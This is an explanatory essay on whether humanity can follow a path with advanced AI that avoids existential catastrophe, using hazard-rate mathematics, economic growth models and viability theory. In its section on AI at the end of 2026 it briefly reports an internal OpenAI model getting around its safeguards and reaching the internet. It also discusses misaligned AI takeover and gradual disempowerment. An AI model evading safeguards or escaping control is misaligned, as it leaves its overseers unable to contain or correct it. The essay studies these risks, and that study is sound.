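# Whether safe long-run paths with advanced AI exist, and whether they can be proved safe

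## What would count as a safe long-run path with advanced AI?

Advanced AI is software that matches or outdoes people across much of intellectual work, perhaps including the design of better AI. Researchers in AI safety, a field that draws on computer science, risk analysis and philosophy, study whether humanity can live alongside such systems without ever losing its future. In 1965, before the field existed, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines still. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that a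 superintelligent machine would have no urge to preserve itself unless somebody programmed one in.

People who argue about this often confuse the claim that a safe course exists with the claim that somebody can show in advance that a particular course is safe. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the first claim on 30 November 2026. He wrote that risks never fall to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei could still be right, but a reader who believes him still doesn't know which choices are the right ones, or how to check that a course is safe before the world depends on it.

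### The claim and its terms

An *existential catastrophe* ("catastrophe" for short) is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how safeguards against AI could fail, divides this into three endpoints. In extinction, no humans are left alive. In irreversible collapse, survivors have permanently lost the ability to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people live on, maybe in comfort, but have no real influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it.

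Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use a narrower test, human extinction, because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that it matters. This test is easier to meet. A world of healthy, well-fed people whom machines govern forever would pass it but fail the wider one. The wider test is harder to apply, as Sienicki and Sienicki admit, because somebody must judge which kinds of influence count and whose interests they serve. They also allow that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* might not end humanity's prospects if some successor carried on what people value.

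A *path* is one possible course of events from now on. A *plan* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation that may arise, and the world's response to the plan determines which path occurs. Safety is a property of plans rather than paths, because a dangerous plan can still lead to a path without accidents, as when a driver crosses a busy junction with his eyes shut and gets home unharmed.

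So a plan is *safe at level p* if, under it, the probability that no catastrophe ever happens is at least p. At p = 0.99, the chance of catastrophe over all future time is at most one in a hundred. This is a demanding standard, because even a small risk can add up if it comes back every century. There is no agreed value for p, and Amodei doesn't put a number on "very small". The probability expresses uncertainty about which path will come about, so it depends on who is assessing it and with what evidence, and two careful people can rate the same plan differently.

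The central claim, or *existence claim*, is that there is a plan, open to actual people, under which the probability that no catastrophe ever happens is at least p. The claim requires only that such a plan exists, not that anyone can identify it. "Open to actual people" rules out plans that need a wise world government, which nobody has, or a degree of trust between rival states that nobody knows how to create. A plan may include finding things out, as in "Study the problem for ten years, then choose between these options based on the results", so the claim can be true even though nobody today could write down the later steps.

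Most public estimates of risk concern the course the world is already on, so they aren't direct evidence about whether a safe path exists. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI systems kill all humans within ten years above 10%. If he is right, the present course is not safe at level 0.9, though a better plan still might be.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what its developers, or humanity, intend. Being able to align a superintelligence doesn't imply having a safe plan, or vice versa. A plan under which nobody builds a superintelligence doesn't need to align one. Alignment also doesn't rule out misuse, which, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, can begin with a system that works exactly as intended for a user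 with harmful purposes. Refusing to build superintelligence isn't enough for safety either if Critch and Krueger are right that systems short of human-level intelligence could conceivably cause extinction. They also distinguish existential safety from the everyday safety of existing products, since a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones can give its users a false sense of security.

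### Four separate questions

Physics allows the simplest candidate plan, in which everybody stops training more capable models, because no law of nature forces anyone to start a training run. It is less clear whether stopping would provide a high level of safety, because "no catastrophe ever" covers every kind of catastrophe, including engineered plagues, as well as those caused by AI. Critch and Krueger note that safe and powerful AI could in principle automate defences against those other dangers. A world that stopped would not have those automated defences.

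*Could the actual governments and companies follow it?* Amodei thinks they could not follow a path that requires a stop. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay passage that appears in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces another passage of the essay, which describes the race behind this judgement: the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs an AI company, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat.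 But the split over his September call for only a slowdown also suggests that a stop is infeasible. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it.

*Does anyone know which plan would work?* Lotz describes rival ideas within two companies. According to Axios, some Anthropic employees have come to think that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputes that reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. More than one of these ideas might work, or none. If anyone at these companies knows which,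 they have not yet persuaded their colleagues.

*Could anyone prove that it is safe?* A *formal proof* is a derivation from stated assumptions by fixed rules, each step of which a machine can check. To prove anything about an AI system, one also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Sienicki and Sienicki give a small proof that shows both what the method can deliver and where it stops. Suppose a system chooses among a finite set of policies (a policy is a plan for a machine). Let S be a policy's expected score under the written specification, and H its expected score under what people really want. Assume that S and H differ by at most ε for every policy in the set. The system picks the policy s with the highest S. Let h be the policy that people would have picked, the one with the highest H. Then

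H(h) ≤ S(h) + ε ≤ S(s) + ε ≤ H(s) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the assumption about ε, and the middle one holds because s has the best written score. So people lose at most 2ε by optimising the written version. If the two scores never differ by more than one point out of a hundred, the loss is at most two points.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. If the scores leave out a critical constraint, or deduct only a little for a ruined world, the theorem holds and the outcome can still be terrible. The theorem also needs its assumption about the gap to hold for every policy. A gap that looks small on tested examples may be far larger for the unusual policies that a strong optimiser finds, in which case the assumption is false and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

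A yes to an earlier question leaves the later ones open. A worldwide stop is physically possible, but governments may never agree to one. Governments and companies may be able to carry out a safe plan that nobody can tell apart from similar plans that end badly. Engineers might have good reason to trust a plan, based on long tests and sound theory, without a proof that a machine could check line by line. But a proof that a plan people can actually follow is safe at level p would establish a yes to every question, provided its assumptions were true of the real world. The absence of a proof settles very little, since people could follow a safe plan by luck and never learn how safe it was.

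The answers can also change with p. Someone may reasonably believe that a followable plan exists at level 0.9 but doubt that one exists at 0.999, so two people who argue about "safe AI" without naming a level may not disagree.

### Disasters with a way back, and losses without one

"Safe" here means only that humanity does not permanently lose its future. A disaster that kills an enormous number of people is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors keep or can rebuild a viable civilisation and still have a say in its direction. A plan could therefore be safe at level 0.99 and still carry a high chance of a war that kills hundreds of millions.

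Sienicki and Sienicki set out the accounting. Let D be a specified AI-related disaster on the scale of civilisation (they call it a "catastrophe", without the "existential"). Let E be an existential catastrophe, in any of its three forms, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three, given that D happens. Then

P(E) = P(D) × (1 − Q) + P(E without D).

The chance of a permanent loss is the chance of a disaster times the chance that its damage is permanent, plus the chance of a permanent loss without any such disaster. The formula follows from the multiplication rule of probability and doesn't assume that causes are independent. It only splits the total risk into parts, and the paper gives no estimates for them.

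Suppose, using invented figures, that under some plan the chance of a disaster over the whole future is 10%, that humanity would avoid permanent loss after a disaster 95% of the time, and that the chance of permanent loss without a disaster is 2%. Disasters then contribute 0.5% to the chance of permanent loss, and the total is 2.5%. If these are all the ways to a catastrophe, the plan is safe at level 0.975. Halving the chance of disaster lowers the total only to 2.25%, while halving the chance of permanent loss without a disaster lowers it to 1.5%. Other figures could reverse that order, but the chance of permanent loss without a disaster can't be left out without an argument that it is zero.

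The paper's main example of a permanent loss without a disaster is accumulated delegation. Institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems are quicker or more reliable, and each handover may be reasonable on its own. Together, the handovers can weaken the bodies through which people contest decisions and change objectives, until officials keep their formal authority but can no longer change anything. On this account, delegation is harmless as long as people can take the decisions back.

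Permanent loss is hard to establish. A society that has lain in ruins for three centuries may recover in the fourth, so failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will. Anyone claiming that a loss is irreversible has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Extinction would require a further mechanism, because human populations are scattered and live in very different conditions, and a process that wrecked global institutions would still have to reach all the survivors. For these reasons, catastrophe is harder to bring about than a list of frightening capabilities suggests. That doesn't justify less caution, though, because the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a disaster may be the same ones that recovery depends on.

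An assessor also cannot calculate Q by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint unless the three endpoints are independent. If each chance is 90%, multiplying gives about 73%. But if a single cause would bring about all three endpoints together, the chance of avoiding them all is 90%.

### Where AI stood at the end of 2026

The question is pressing because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and its developers have begun to hold parts of that work back. On 5 November 2026, after an eleven-week inquiry, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with most of the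 acceleration by October 2026 due to AI and with human researchers still in control. The growth figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models, according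 to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It nevertheless accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

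## Can the total risk stay small over an unlimited future?

Anthropic's delay lasts weeks, but the existence claim covers all future time. Even if the risk in any one year is too small to notice, the total risk can grow to near certainty over thousands of years or level off at a modest amount, depending on how quickly the yearly risk shrinks.

### The condition for lasting survival

Number the years from now on, and let pₙ be the probability of a catastrophe in year n, given that none has happened before. Assume that no single year is certain to bring one. The chance of getting through the first n years is then

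(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The years needn't be independent, because each factor is already conditional on survival up to that point. As n grows without limit, the product stays above zero if the yearly probabilities have a finite sum, and falls to zero otherwise.

Both halves have short proofs. For any p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the product is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without bound, this upper limit goes to zero, and so does the product. If the sum is finite, the probabilities after some year add up to less than one half, so the chance of a later catastrophe, given survival to that year, is also below one half. There are only finitely many earlier factors and all are positive, so the overall chance of survival stays above zero.

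In continuous time, the *hazard rate* takes the place of the yearly probabilities. It is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Add it up over all future time and the result is the *cumulative risk*, X. The chance that no catastrophe ever happens is

e^(−X),

which is positive only if X is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build their economic theory of survival on this formula. X is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a conversion: a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe, while a 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

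The table shows how much the shape of the hazard curve matters. It gives the chance that no catastrophe has happened by each date under four invented hazard rates.

| Hazard rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% a year at first, halving every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
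| 1% a year at first, halving every 10 years | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.01/(1 + t) a year, after t years | 95% | 93% | 91% | 87% | 0 |

A constant risk of 0.1% a year starts out ten times lower than a risk of 1% a year that halves every 50 years, but over 1,000 years it adds up to more. The sum of the halving risk's yearly values converges to about 0.72, so later centuries add little to it.

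The hazard 0.01/(1 + t) also falls for ever, but too slowly. Its running total is 0.01 × ln(1 + t), which has no upper limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. However, the chance of survival doesn't drop to one half until roughly 10³⁰ years have passed, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A proof that a plan with this hazard leads to certain catastrophe would be correct, but it would give nobody a practical reason to reject the plan. A theorem about an infinite future needs a time scale before people can learn much from it about any period they care about.

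Conversely, a high safety level allows almost no total risk. A 99% chance of surviving for ever requires the cumulative risk to stay within about 0.01. A constant risk of 0.1% a year reaches that limit in ten years. To stay within it, a risk that starts at 1% a year would have to halve about every eight months, and one that starts at 0.1% a year about every seven years. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may impose, for example at 1% a month. One company operating at that cap would reach the limit in a month. The cap is meant only for a dangerous period of rapid development, but even a short time near it rules out a 99% chance of long-run survival.

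Natural hazards also add to the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only catastrophes that people cause, but they cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the chance of natural causes ending humanity is below one in 870,000 a year. At that upper bound, natural hazards alone would use up the 0.01 in under 9,000 years, and they too would make catastrophe certain if the rate never fell. So a plan that is safe over an unlimited future has to include defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as a solution to AI risk.

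### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The figure of 0.1% a year is a working assumption from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Other economists often repeat it, but nobody has measured it. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is at least ten times too high.

An assessor who finds both men equally credible should average the chances of survival under each hazard rate, not the rates themselves. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at Ng's, which is a tenth of Stern's, so the average is about 18%. A constant hazard of 0.017% a year would give the same result, much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. High-hazard worlds mostly end early, so they contribute little to the chance of surviving a long time.

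Worlds where the cumulative risk is infinite add nothing to the average chance of surviving forever, because the chance in each of them is zero. An assessor who is 30% confident that the risk will fall fast enough to keep the total finite therefore can't put the chance of surviving forever above 30%, however safe the other worlds are. To call a plan safe at level 0.99 over unlimited time, an assessor would need a reason to be at least 99% confident that the risk will fall that fast under the plan.

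### Growth, wealth and the price of safety

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who writes about AI, offer an economic argument. They first assume that there is no policy and that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The risk at each level is then the hazard rate there multiplied by the time society spends there. Passing through a dangerous stretch twice as fast therefore halves its risk, even though the yearly hazard may rise sooner and alarm the people living through it.

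If cumulative risk is finite, faster progress lowers it. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, though a permanent one might make it finite. Permanently halting progress while the hazard is above zero is eventually fatal, because the risk accumulates without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might well have been lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the invention of modern biotechnology again. If such shocks repeated the century enough times, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

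This holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample. Suppose the hazard is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is technology and the second factor represents safety measures that improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the cumulative risk is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1, so faster growth can reduce the chance of surviving forever from positive to zero.

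Gan's model applies the same concern to AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model, but that knowledge may not arrive in time. In one scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then does the development it would otherwise have done. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to work as intended, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 8%, compared with 75% if the laboratory develops AI at full speed. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

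In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology at level A makes consumption of A possible, and the planner picks a fraction x of it, between 0 and 1, so that actual consumption is C = A × x. The rest goes on safety, either as spending (on detecting pandemics, say) or as income lost because the planner bans something profitable but dangerous. The hazard rate is

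δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same. Cutting x lowers the hazard, with diminishing returns. The planner maximises people's expected welfare over time, but discounts the future and may give the distant future little weight. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

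A poor society gains a lot from each extra unit of consumption and has a less valuable future to protect, so the planner sets x at 1 and spends nothing on safety. The hazard then rises at α times the growth rate of technology, g. At some point the balance tips. People are rich enough that another increase in consumption means little to them, while a catastrophe would cost them more than ever, and the planner begins to cut x. From then on the hazard falls, eventually at a rate of

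g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the inverted U that economists have drawn for pollution, which first rises with income and then declines.

Survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, the same too-slow decline as in the table, though with a much larger constant under the paper's example values. Below 1, the hazard settles at a fixed positive rate. Technology must also grow fast enough to make the planner rich in time to limit the accumulating risk. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it has to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

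That simulation starts in 1949 and assumes 2% growth a year. Its parameters δ̄, α and β are chosen so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, Stern's figure. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now and then declines at a long-run rate of 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving from today onward is roughly 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

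The 65% comes from a model in which a single planner governs the world, never makes a mistake, and knows exactly what each sacrifice will achieve. Real governments have to choose among plans whose effects they can't foresee. Even with the planner's advantages, the plan in the example is far from safe at level 0.99, partly because the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. A planner who cared more about later generations would start cutting risk earlier. The parameters are also illustrative, so the 65% shouldn't be given much weight as an estimate. The useful result is that long-run survival is possible even in a world where every technical advance, taken alone, increases the danger.

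### Risk from taking the next step

The danger discussed so far comes from being at a given level of technology. *State vs. step risk*, a forum reference page, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with separating this *state risk* from the *step risk* of moving to a new level. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and the total chance of one grows with every year of waiting. Training an AI system whose abilities nobody can predict is a step risk. Gan points out that AI brings both, because a model already in use has more chances to cause harm the longer it runs. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk, and it lowers the step risk only if people use the time to make the steps safer.

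The economist Charles Jones modelled pure step risk in 2016 as a game of Russian roulette. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner present it, equal proportional improvements in technology, such as doublings, carry the same danger whether they take a year or a century. Growing from level A₀ to level A₁ then carries a cumulative risk of δ̄ × ln(A₁/A₀). If technology grows for ever and nobody makes the later steps safer, the total is infinite. Stopping growth keeps it finite, and when γ is above 1, Jones's planner does stop at some finite level of technology.

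In Jones's richer model, inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that growth isn't bad in itself in that model, but is worth less than safety and competes with it for the same inventors.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise the roulette by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without any policy response, faster progress lowers the cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. In Jones's case, ζ is 1. AI could easily be a field with ζ above 1, where running experiments simultaneously is more dangerous than running the same ones in sequence, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next.

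If an optimal planner has already begun to cut risk, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk for any ζ up to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This apparently strong result for speed depends on the assumption that one safety effort covers every experiment under way at the time. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, since each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and they don't claim to have settled how growth affects step risk.

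In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, dated 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) recast the argument around the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk. They conclude that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. However, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, faster growth increases step risk, and the safest growth rate can be finite. That rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

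2PM goes further and concludes that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That's true of a permanent freeze on all technology at a constant positive hazard, but it doesn't show that a pause is a mistake. Five extra years at 0.1% a year lower the chance of survival by at most half a percentage point. If people use those years to cut the risk of the next step by more than that, the pause improves the overall chance of survival. The theorem also doesn't cover a slowdown in one technology while vaccines and other defences keep improving. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly deny having given an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

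### Is there a time of perils?

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have all suggested that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a period of unusual danger that ends either in catastrophe or in lasting safety. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord, a philosopher, uses the term *existential security* for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Under the finite-sum condition, the risk per year must keep falling toward zero if security is to last without limit. Over shorter periods, a constant risk can be low enough. For example, a risk of one in a million per year gives a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 years. In both cases, the institutions or AI systems that hold the risk down must keep serving that purpose for as long as the danger exists.

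Eliminating this century's risk would secure a long future only if something also brought later risks down. Suppose that every century carries the same risk r. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then (1 − r)/r, which is four if r is 20%. If people made the present century perfectly safe but changed nothing later, the expected number would rise to 1/r, or five. The gain is one century, whatever the value of r.

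The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model of this kind, taken from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Pessimists, who think existential risk is very high, often conclude that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad replies that if high risk persists, the future will be short and saving it will be less valuable. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that the risk will soon fall to a very low level, and he finds little support for that assumption. Thorstad is arguing about the value of reducing risk, but his objection applies equally to the claim that safe long-run paths exist, because the fact that humanity needs the danger to pass to have a long future is not evidence that it will pass.

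Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it well, and they offer the Kuznets curve as a defence. Thorstad had already examined an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's, which first appeared in the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). According to *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's paper, he thinks the model is the best argument for the hypothesis but fails because it treats consumption as the driver of risk, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. For example, consuming less would not by itself make a society safe from engineered viruses.

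In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe their current model is robust to this criticism. They are right in a narrow sense, because technology now enters the hazard formula directly and, with policy held fixed, more of it always means more danger. But the model still depends heavily on the condition β > α. When x is replaced with C/A, the hazard becomes δ̄ × C^β / A^(β − α). A society content with its present standard of living could therefore lower its risk with every advance in technology, by putting all the new capacity into protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if β were no greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

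The assumption is plausible for pandemics, since a rich country can pay for clean air and vaccine stockpiles that a poor one can't. It is harder to defend for superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control such a system, more money won't necessarily buy the knowledge, and it may buy a larger system first. Actual policy is also far from what the planner would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on existential risk even by ordinary economic standards. The Kuznets curve explains how the danger could pass, which Thorstad said was missing, but nobody has shown that its conditions hold for AI.

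### How much risk would a planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study what level of safety a benevolent planner would choose for transformative AI, which they define as AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people, without help. They compare a future of enormous abundance with several in which a misaligned system takes over and humanity dies out, immediately or later. A planner with a realistic degree of risk aversion would spend heavily to reduce even a small probability of extinction, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if that probability can't be brought to zero.

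This follows from a ceiling on welfare. If extra consumption loses its value fast enough, even infinite wealth can make people only so much better off. Suppose present life provides 90% of the highest possible welfare (an invented figure), abundance would provide all of it, and extinction counts as zero. A gamble that brings either abundance or, with probability q, extinction then has an expected welfare of 1 − q, against 0.9 for staying put, so no amount of abundance justifies a risk above 10%. The closer people already are to the ceiling, the less risk they should take. Growiec and Prettner's result reverses only if welfare can rise without limit, and even then their planner gives up a remarkable amount for safety. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

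In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ > 1 means that welfare has a ceiling. This assumption lets their society grow safe as it grows rich, but it also makes Growiec and Prettner's planner wary of transformative AI and makes Jones's planner stop. Whether refusing transformative AI is safer depends on the hazard that remains without it. If the world still faced a constant risk of 0.1% a year from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, refusing would give it more time, but the total hazard over an unlimited future would still be infinite.

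## What does it take to show that a safe path exists?

The hazard rates discussed so far have followed either a fixed curve or the choices of one idealised planner. Showing that a safe path exists requires a search among all the plans open to people, including plans that respond to events. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, provides methods for this kind of search.

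### Where safety is still possible

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed *viability theory*, the study of whether a system can stay within set bounds. Control theorists often look for the course that is best by some measure. Aubin (1982) points out in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* that this approach assumes a decision-maker who knows enough about the future to rate every course. He asks only which courses always keep the system within its bounds. This suits existential safety, which requires that an existential catastrophe never happens.

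The theory's main concept is the *viability kernel*. Aubin introduced it at a meeting in 1985, according to *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995). Let K be the set of all situations, or *states*, within the bounds. The viability kernel of K is the set of starting states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K for ever. For the existence claim, K contains every state in which no catastrophe has happened. If chance plays no part and today's state is in the kernel, a safe path exists. If today's state is outside it, catastrophe will come whatever anyone does.

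Requiring at least one acceptable course is a weak condition. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) distinguishes states with at least one acceptable course from states where every course is acceptable. The viability kernel includes both a state with one safe course among a million and a state where nothing can go wrong.

The kernel can be much smaller than K. A lorry 30 metres from a cliff, with a stopping distance of 50 metres and no room to turn, hasn't crashed yet, but no driver can keep it from going over. It is in a *trap*, a situation from which no plan leads back to safety. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a way to find traps. The method starts with the set of states that have some action that avoids immediate failure. It removes every action that leads outside the set, then every state with no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.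 Suppose state 1 can lead to itself or to state 2, state 2 leads only to state 3, and state 3 leads only to catastrophe. State 3 drops out first, then state 2, and the kernel is state 1 alone. A check that looked only one step ahead would have classed state 2 as safe.

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, use related ideas to sort possible states of the Earth system, by which they mean the planet together with its societies and economies. They picture humanity in a small boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark stretches. Sunny states are the desirable ones, for example those with decent living standards. The current is what happens by default, and rowing is deliberate management. These are their main regions:

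| Region | What the people in the boat can do |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Stop rowing and stay in the sun for ever |
| Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Stay in the sun by rowing for ever, or reach a shelter through the dark |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun by rowing for ever, with no way to a shelter |
| Eddy | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abyss | Perhaps enjoy some sun, but end up in a trench |
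| Trench | Never reach the sun again |

*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) restates this scheme in Aubin's terms. The first four regions together make up the viability kernel of the sunny states.

If "dark" means existential catastrophe, there are no lakes or eddies, because nobody returns from such a catastrophe. The remaining regions are shelters, glades, backwaters, traps (the sunny part of an abyss) and catastrophe itself. A safe path exists from a backwater as well as from a shelter, but in a backwater every later generation has to keep intervening to stay safe. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail and can never stop, because they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly.

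The answer also depends on where people draw the bounds. In a simple model of the carbon cycle, Heitzig and colleagues find a shelter around the point where the system settles by itself. If they had required more carbon on land than there is at that point, there would have been no shelter. They chose their models for simplicity and set some parameter values arbitrarily, so the models don't show which region the real Earth is in.

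### Adding chance

Every real plan carries some risk, so a kernel that only sorts states into safe and doomed is too crude. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define a kernel at confidence level β as the set of states from which some plan keeps the system within bounds with probability at least β. This is the same idea as "safe at level p", except that the system only has to stay within bounds until a fixed date.

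Let V(x) be the best achievable chance of survival from state x. It satisfies

V(x) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(y | x, a) × V(y), with V(catastrophe) = 0,

where P(y | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state y, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best survival probability from a state is therefore the highest expected survival probability of the next state that any action can provide. With a fixed end date, an assessor starts there, gives every surviving state the value 1, and works backwards one step at a time. Doyen and De Lara prove that this gives the best probability any plan can reach, and that taking the maximising action in each state reaches it.

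They don't cover an unlimited future, but the method extends to one. As the end date moves further away, each state's value never rises, so it approaches a limit. If there are finitely many states and actions, this limit is the best chance of surviving for ever. The equation alone doesn't determine V, since V = 0 everywhere also satisfies it when no state is fixed at 1. The right solution is the largest one that never exceeds 1.

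Doyen and De Lara illustrate the method with a marker that must stay on a line with three positions, left, middle and right. At each step a controller has to move it one place left or right. There is also a 1% chance that it is pushed one place left, and a 1% chance that it is pushed one place right. From either end, the controller can safely aim for the middle. From the middle, it has to aim for an end, and a push in the same direction carries the marker off the line. A list of moves written in advance could take the marker off the line after a single push because, unlike a plan, it doesn't respond to the current state.

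Doyen and De Lara put the chance of lasting 40 steps from the middle at about 67%, which seems to be a mistake. Their calculation leaves the marker in the middle after a step without a push, but their rules move it to an end. The rules as stated give about 82%. All three positions are therefore in the kernel at level 0.8, but none is in it at level 0.9. The best chance of lasting forever is zero, because the 1% danger recurs and never shrinks.

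### Go ahead or prepare?

In an invented example, people can go ahead with a dangerous technology now or prepare for ten years first. Succeeding with the technology ends the risk for good, and preparation does nothing until it is complete. The dangers depend on which of two possible worlds is real.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of going ahead now | 20% | 5% |
| Risk in each year of preparation | 0.5% | 2% |
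| Risk of going ahead after ten years | 2% | 2% |
| **Survival if people go ahead now** | **80.0%** | **95.0%** |
| **Survival if people prepare first** | **93.2%** | **80.1%** |

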